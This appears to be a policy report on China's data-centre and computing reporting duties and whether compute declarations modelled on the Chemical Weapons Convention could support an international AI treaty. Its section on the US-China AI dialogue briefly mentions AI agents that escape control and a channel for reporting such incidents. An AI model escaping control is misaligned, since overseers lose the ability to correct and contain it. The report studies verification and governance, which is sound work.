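MIIT's plan for connecting computing resources aims to link the public capacity of leading companies by 2026 and largely standardise connections nationwide by 2028. It sets targets for the government and industry, but doesn't by itself require private companies to report anything.

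Shanghai's industry commission (2026) also offers subsidies, under its scheme for 2026, to companies that rent AI computing from unaffiliated suppliers to develop models or AI agents. Applicants must disclose what they rent, but companies that don't apply can keep their rentals private.

### The duties side by side

| Source | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | How often | Status | Penalty |
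|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom licence | Sellers of data centre services, to MIIT or its provincial branch | Business, networks and staff | Yearly | Compulsory | For operating without a licence, 3 to 5 times illegal income |
| Energy review | Developers of large projects, to energy officials | Expected energy use | Before construction | Compulsory | Officials can stop a project that breaks mandatory standards |
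| Energy-use report | Large energy users, to energy officials | Energy use and efficiency | Yearly | Compulsory | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan if not corrected |
| Energy checks | Listed centres, to the local industry department | Energy use and PUE | Yearly rounds | Compulsory for listed centres | Depends on the violation |
| MIIT data centre survey | Centres above 100 racks, to MIIT | Data for each centre | 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds, among others | Official instruction | None named |
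| National computing survey | Data centre operators, to the NDRC, MIIT and NDA | Capacity, racks, chip numbers, share of Chinese chips | Once, for 31 March 2025 | Official instruction | "Accountability", but apparently no set fine |
| NDA data survey | Central state companies and some technology companies, to the NDA | Company-wide capacity, AI share | Yearly | Compulsory | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Algorithm and AI registration | Providers of certain public services, to the internet regulator | Algorithm, training data and safety | At launch and after changes | Compulsory | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for algorithm filings |
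| Shanghai computing platforms | Suppliers that join, to the city | Type and scale of computing | While connected | Voluntary | None named |
| Shanghai rental subsidies | Companies that apply, to the city | Rented AI computing | With each application | Voluntary | None for staying out |
| MIIT interconnection plan | Nobody directly | Targets for linking public capacity | By 2026 and 2028 | Plan | None |

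### China's official total

An MIIT vice minister announced in April 2026 that China had 1,882 EFLOPS (1.88 million PFLOPS) of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). "Intelligent" means suited to AI. CGTN gives the same total and specifies 16-bit calculations. An unsigned web post, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, attributes a higher figure for July to the NDA, but this is unconfirmed.

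The official total equals the rated capacity of about 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 6 million of the older A100s. China has a mix of Nvidia, Chinese and other chips, and the total doesn't show how many of each.

| Date | AI computing capacity, million PFLOPS | Standard racks, million | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.79 | 10.85 | MIIT |
| End of 2025 | 1.59 | 13.73 | NDA |
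| End of March 2026 | 1.88 | – | MIIT |

The June figures come from a report on MIIT's speech at a computing conference, and the December figures from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If both are right and comparable, China's AI computing capacity doubled in six months, while the number of racks grew by 27 per cent. Operators may have installed much faster chips, since a rack of AI servers has far more computing power than a rack of ordinary ones. But different agencies announced the figures, and part of the jump may come from counting more centres or counting them differently.

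Neither announcement explains how officials calculated the total. MIIT's register of data centres is the most likely starting point, because it lists centres individually. The yearly surveys alone couldn't produce a new total every quarter, so officials probably also use updates from the platforms, provinces or large operators, or estimate growth between surveys.

Provinces also publish their own counts. Jiangsu had 284 working data centres and 65.51 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That capacity was about 4 per cent of the national total at the time. An outsider can't check these totals against individual centres.

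### A training run that nobody reports

Suppose a private AI company in Hangzhou rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company for three months to train a new model. The chips are in the cloud company's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The cloud company registers the centre with MIIT and reports its energy use. If the NDA survey covers the company, it also reports one capacity figure for all its sites. In the 2025 survey, it would also have reported the number of chips. The cloud company is not clearly required to name the AI company as the tenant in any of these reports.

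The AI company may also fill in the NDA survey, but the survey defines a company's capacity as what it has "built", so the company could reasonably leave out the chips it rents. Only national laboratories and certain state laboratories have to report owned and rented capacity separately. Technology companies also report in the survey how many large models they have, but any model with more than about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) counts as large. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has more than ten times that many parameters.

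A company has to register a model and describe its training data if it offers the model to the public as a chatbot, but not if it keeps the model for its own researchers. It doesn't have to report in either case that it used 10,000 chips for three months, so a compute declaration that covered large training runs would need a new question about chip use.

It would also need regular reports of how many chips of each model are at each site and who controls the rented ones. Operators should already have most of this information, because a cloud company has to know what it owns and whom to bill.

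### One ministry for chemicals and computing

MIIT, which collects China's chemical reports, also regulates telecoms and data centres. It is the first-listed author of the 2023 national plan for computing infrastructure, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

Different parts of MIIT seem to do this work, though. The National CWC Implementation Office handles the chemical reports. MIIT's notices on data centre surveys have a file code for communications, and its notice on the 2026 energy checks has one for energy saving. The ministry's leaders could tell all three parts to cooperate, but the officials who check chemical reports may not know the ones who survey data centres.

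The overlap is greater in local government. Shanghai's industry commission sets fines for chemical companies, runs the computing surveys and checks data centres' energy use. Even there, the computing and energy notices have different file codes, which suggests that separate offices handle them.

MIIT regulates telecoms through a communications administration that it runs directly in each province, whereas the industry departments that collect chemical reports belong to the provincial governments. MIIT sent its notice on connecting computing resources to both, and Guangdong's two offices are listed separately as issuers of a joint notice on computing projects. There is no public sign that the communications administrations share inspectors with the offices that handle chemical reports, and they would have little reason to, since checking a chemical reactor takes different skills from checking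 a rack of AI chips.

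## Could China make compute operators declare as chemical plants do?

China could almost certainly order the companies that run AI data centres to declare their chips, and most of them would probably file something. China's record on chemical declarations is decent evidence of this, but weaker evidence that the figures would be accurate, and it gives little reason to think Beijing would want to send them abroad.

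### The argument in steps

An argument for copying the chemical system would go like this:

1. Many private chemical plants in China report to the government every year.
2. They do so under a treaty that lets foreign inspectors check the reports.
3. AI data centres resemble chemical plants closely enough for the same method to work.
4. China could therefore collect yearly reports from compute operators and let foreign inspectors check them.

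The claim about private plants is probably true, but China doesn't publish how many of its 1,450 declared sites are private. Most plants that report also lose very little by doing so, so their reports don't show how a company would behave if it had much to lose by being honest.

Most Chinese chemical plants probably report because of Chinese law, local officials and the low cost of compliance rather than treaty inspections. An ordinary organic chemical plant has about a 1 per cent chance of an OPCW visit in a given year, and a plant that never reports has practically none. Beijing could therefore collect figures on computing without any treaty. But it would need foreign inspectors to convince Washington, which is unlikely to believe Chinese figures that nobody outside China has checked.

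The conclusion also depends on what "could" means. A government may have the legal power to demand a figure but lack the staff to collect it, or it may collect a false figure. It may also be able to obtain an accurate figure but prefer not to.

### Law and staff

Legally requiring compute operators to declare would be the easy part. The State Council issued its chemical regulations sixteen months before the Convention took effect, so it didn't need a treaty in force to bind companies, and it could issue similar regulations for computing. In the national survey of March 2025, operators were already asked how many chips they had, which is more direct evidence about compute operators than anything in the chemical record. The chemical system adds a precedent for passing company data to an international body and letting foreigners check it.

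The Statistics Law keeps companies' answers to the yearly data survey confidential, so officials couldn't forward all the figures they already have. A site-by-site declaration would need its own legal basis, like the article in Order 48 that ties the chemical reports to China's declaration.

Licences would give the government leverage over some compute operators but not others, because generally only companies that sell computing power need one. Chemical companies without licences make things like aspirin, but unlicensed compute operators could include a company training its own large models on its own chips, which is the kind of operator a treaty on AI would need to cover.

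Collecting the forms should be manageable. By official figures, China's AI computing capacity in March 2026 was equivalent to about 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips, so at most about 380 sites could have had the capacity of 5,000 H100s or more. Most data centres are much smaller. Jiangsu's 284 working centres had an average AI capacity of about 230 H100s at the end of 2025, and at most 13 of them could have reached 5,000.

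Learning to check the forms would take longer. A provincial reviewer who can spot an implausible figure for pesticide output would not necessarily spot an implausible number of chips. China released its catalogue of organic chemicals 25 years after it began preparing its chemical industry for the Convention.

### What AI researchers take from the Convention

Researchers on AI governance have borrowed from arms control for several years. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training run. His scheme would also track the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret.

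*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts verification methods by what they require of the suspected country. Some need little or no access to it, some need its approval, and some depend on rules about the hardware. Chemical-style inspections are in the second group because inspectors can't get in without the host's cooperation, as the pandemic showed.

Recent work is more specific about what governments would want to know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats locating AI compute as a goal in itself, alongside checking that nobody is using known chips for a large training run and that evaluations of AI models are authentic. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, reduces these goals to knowing where the chips are,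 how companies use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. A declaration on the chemical model would mostly tell governments where the chips are.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is the proposal that copies the OPCW most directly. It proposes audits of major data centres and challenge inspections of facilities that may have exceeded a computing limit. It also adds measures that the chemical system lacks, such as automatic reporting from the chips and cloud companies' usage logs tied to customers' verified identities.

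*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) credits the OPCW's system with making covert weapons programmes hard to sustain, but the record in China supports a weaker claim. Routine inspectors there visit only declared sites and, as the paper notes, the OPCW has never carried out a challenge inspection, so the record is mainly evidence about whether declarations are correct, not whether they are complete. The paper also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations for both, and a compute treaty would need to do the same.

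*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a strong analogy between AI chips and chemical weapons precursors such as thiodiglycol. Both have many ordinary uses, and both are easier to control than what people make with them. But the paper says the comparison has significant limitations. It also discusses financial regulation, which relies on banks to report on their customers, and notes that a company using its own chips on its own premises has no such intermediary.

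*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would move nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, whereas the Convention leaves chemical plants where they are. The draft cites as a precedent the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that Convention members declared, most of which the OPCW has confirmed as destroyed. Those were weapons plants that governments had agreed to give up, so they are a poor guide to how a government would treat an industry it wants to expand.

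In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small centres too.

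None of these works seems to use China's own chemical declarations as evidence. They borrow the Convention's design, and the draft treaty's example of a country putting the Convention into national law is the United States. If anyone has argued from the behaviour of Chinese chemical plants to that of Chinese data centres, the argument isn't prominent.

### How a data centre differs from a chemical plant

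| | Chemical plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites in China | 1,450 declared for 2022 | At most about 380 with the capacity of 5,000 H100s |
| Visibility | Buildings are easy to see, output isn't | Power use is easy to see, chips and their work aren't |
| Moving the asset | Slow, because reactors and pipes are built in | Quick, but the chips need another site with enough power |
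| Who decides how to use it | Usually the operator | Often a tenant |
| Trade secrets | Recipes, costs and customers | Chip stocks, training plans and customers' data |
| Military use | Banned as a weapon | No general ban |
| Strategic value | Low for most products | High |

China's small number of large AI sites would make compute declarations easier to check. If a treaty copied the Convention's limit of 20 visits a year, inspectors could visit at least 5 per cent of those sites annually, compared with 1.4 per cent of China's Schedule 3 and ordinary chemical plants.

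An operator could move its chips, which it couldn't do with a chemical plant, but it would struggle to find somewhere else to run them. Ten thousand chips fit in about 1,250 servers, which a few dozen lorries could carry away. The servers would then need a building that can power and cool them, and few buildings have a spare 12 megawatts.

Renting is harder to deal with, partly because it crosses borders. The US Commerce Department has restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Convention requires each country to declare the plants on its own territory. If a compute treaty used the same rule, a Chinese company's rental of 10,000 chips in Malaysia would appear only in Malaysia's declaration, or in none if Malaysia hadn't joined the treaty.

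Secrecy is also a bigger concern for compute than for chemicals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, says an ideal system would prove that a country is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. It suggests that a method suitable for aggregate traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. The Convention protects secrets partly by requiring very little information. For a Schedule 3 plant, China gives the OPCW a tonnage range and no recipe. Operators could also declare the number of chips as a range, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from "between one and ten large training runs".

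The largest difference between chemical and compute declarations may be in how they cover military sites. Because the Convention bans chemical weapons outright, China can declare the Schedule 1 facilities of its military's Institute of Chemical Defence as places for protective work. AI has no equivalent ban, and Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use it for sensitive work. China and the United States would probably both insist on leaving military computing out of any declaration. A government could then move a training run to a military site to avoid declaring it.

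### Chips from forbidden suppliers

Unlike ordinary chemical companies, some compute operators would have a reason to hide what they own. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. TechRadar reports that in November 2026 the H200 was the best Nvidia processor Chinese buyers could get through approved licences. An operator that declared newer Nvidia chips would give the United States evidence that someone had evaded its export controls.

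Suppose an operator in Guangdong has 2,000 restricted chips from a distributor in a third country. Owning them may be legal in China, so the operator needn't fear its own government. But if the declaration includes serial numbers, American investigators could ask Nvidia who first bought the chips and trace the later sales. The United States could then prosecute the distributor, and the operator could lose its chip supplier and end up on a US sanctions list.

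Even national totals could be incriminating. In the chemical system, a mismatch between one country's exports and another's imports usually has a mundane explanation. Such an explanation would be harder to find if China declared 300,000 chips of a model that the United States had never licensed for sale there. Some older chips would have arrived legally, before export controls covered them.

It isn't clear how many restricted chips are in China, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips could cause tension in the November talks.

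The chemical industry has a mild version of this problem in companies that make glyphosate without a licence, but the Chinese government has good reason to want those companies found. It may be happy for an AI company to have restricted chips, in which case both the operator and the officials compiling the declaration would want to leave the chips out. The chemical record is of little help here, because the government has no comparable reason to cover for an ordinary pesticide plant.

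An operator might still tell Beijing the truth if it trusted officials not to pass the information on. The Shanghai notice for the 2025 survey doesn't mention chip models or suppliers. There may be ordinary reasons for leaving these out, but the survey shows that officials can learn something useful without asking for the details that are most dangerous for an operator to disclose.

Ownership of the largest AI clusters is probably concentrated, because ten thousand advanced chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and only big companies and governments can buy them. Officials could therefore deal with each owner directly, which makes it less likely that operators would ignore a government order to declare. But if the government also wanted to keep clusters undeclared, having only a few owners would make it easier to coordinate with them quietly.

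Power use would make it hard for an operator to leave a whole site out of its declaration. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, enough to require a yearly energy report under existing Chinese law. The draft treaty on superintelligence also expects that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centres are. Leaving out 2,000 of the site's 10,000 chips would be easier, because they draw only 2.5 megawatts, which the operator could attribute to ordinary servers. Harack and colleagues likewise think that a country watching from outside can learn in broad terms what another is investing in computing and power, but can't reliably tell what its computers are doing.

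The smuggling problem may also shrink. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry. Operators that switch to Chinese chips have no foreign supplier to protect. But declaring Chinese chips would show how many China can make, which its government may be even less willing to reveal.

Negotiators could try to avoid these problems by asking only for each site's total capacity, or by having Washington promise not to use declarations in export cases. Declaring only capacity would in theory protect suppliers fairly well, but without serial numbers, inspectors couldn't tell whether an operator had shown them the same servers at two sites.

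### A declaration for 10,000 chips

The cloud company in the earlier example has a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where a private AI company from Hangzhou rented 10,000 chips for three months. Suppose the chips are all H100s, and that China has joined a compute treaty modelled on the rules for Schedule 2, the strictest class of chemicals with much commercial use. Under the treaty, operators must declare sites with the capacity of more than 500 H100s, and inspectors may visit those above 5,000. These thresholds are invented, but the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, as it is for Schedule 2.

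| Part of the declaration | Chemical rule | Entry for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Declare above one amount, inspect above ten times that amount | 10,000 H100s, so the site is open to inspection |
| Planned activity for 2027, due early November 2026 | Expected quantities and purpose | The same 10,000 chips, and one 90-day training run from April |
| Past activity in 2026, due end of March 2027 | Actual quantities and purpose | 87.6 million chip-hours, of which 21.6 million went to the Hangzhou company's training run |
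| Notice of change | At least five days before the extra activity | 4,000 more chips from 1 August 2027 |
| Records | Keep for three years under Chinese law | Purchases, repairs, rental contracts, power readings and job logs |
| Inspection | At least 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site | Inspectors count the servers and go through the records |

The entries about hardware work reasonably well. Installing 4,000 chips takes weeks, so operators can easily give five days' notice. Counting hardware is also simpler than measuring a chemical reactor's output. Four inspectors, each checking one server a minute, could check all 1,250 servers in just over five hours.

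The first problem is the threshold. If the site had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, its capacity would equal only about 3,150 H100s, and it would fall below the threshold for routine inspection. The treaty would need a conversion rate for every type of chip, including Chinese ones whose makers may not publish reliable specifications. The threshold would also have to change as training methods improve. A tonne of thiodiglycol yields about as much mustard gas today as it did in 1997, but 5,000 chips may train a far more capable model in 2030 than in 2026.

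An operator could also split its chips between sites. Three sites with 4,900 H100s each would hold 14,700 in total, and none would be open to routine inspection. If the pessimistic assumption about training across distant data centres is right, the operator would lose little by doing this.

Chip-hours look like a good equivalent of a chemical plant's stock account. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million in a year. The Hangzhou company used 21.6 million for its training run. If other customers used 54 million and 12 million went to idle time and repairs, all 87.6 million are accounted for.

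But the account would also add up if the Hangzhou company had described its training run as running a chatbot. A chemist can test what is in a tank, but an inspector checking a finished computation has to rely on records that the people who kept them may have changed. Harack and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, because it is very hard to show another country what rules a computation followed.

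A different problem with the forecast is that the cloud company may not know what its customers will do. In the chemical system, the operator that plans to make 900 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride is usually the company that fills in the form. Here the Hangzhou company plans the training that will run at the cloud company's site, so the treaty would have to make customers declare too. China's chemical timetable would require their forecasts by about August 2026 for training runs as late as December 2027. Few AI companies could give an honest forecast that far ahead, and any they gave would be valuable to their rivals.

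An operator can also change how it uses its equipment much faster than it can change the equipment. The cloud company could switch all 10,000 chips from running chatbots to training overnight, without installing anything new. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would perform 10^25 calculations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. A yearly report could arrive more than a year after such a training run had finished.

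During an inspection, protecting secrets and hiding evidence could look the same. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still see the reactor if the operator logs off the office computers, but inspectors at a data centre are there to see the computers themselves. Forty-eight hours is also more than enough time to edit a log, though it is a short time to remove 300 servers unnoticed.

A treaty that covered training runs would therefore need tools that the OPCW has never used on chemical plants. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and adding a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without revealing the underlying data. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing state or company secrets. The hardware would still have to go inside working Chinese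 data centres, which is a much bigger request than a visit from a few inspectors.

Without those tools, negotiators could settle for the part that works, which is declaring each site's location, operator and approximate capacity. These declarations would help other governments notice a large build-up of chips, but not find out what anyone was training.

### Have Washington and Beijing discussed this?

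No public account of the US-China AI dialogue mentions compute declarations. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Bessent said afterwards that the subjects included an emergency hotline, AI agents that escape control, and dangerous non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

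Presidents Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue at their summit later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet again by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject AI or "super intelligence". Both statements say the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and have a channel for reporting incidents.

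Previews of the November talks didn't go much further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the two sides to discuss how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report, and how to include more countries. Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

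Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government explained how anyone would monitor this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

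United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place, or account of what it covered. Declarations weren't an obvious next topic for outside commentators. Three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two sides should discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system.

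The incident channel is the item on the agenda closest to a declaration. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies would report to their government, and the government would pass on what crossed the threshold, much as it does with chemicals. A working channel would be useful practice for declaring compute, but a company reporting an escaped AI agent wouldn't have to reveal how many chips it owns or who sold them.

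Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China's complaints in the following weeks fit that view. On 1 December its commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with rules on advanced chips and remote access to overseas computing, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

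Those rules could also be something to bargain with. China benefited from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, gaining a legal claim on Japan over abandoned weapons and keeping its access to trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. Legal access to better AI chips, in exchange for declaring where they are, would be a comparable offer and would give operators less reason to buy from smugglers. But Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological advantage over China, so Washington seems unlikely to make such an offer.
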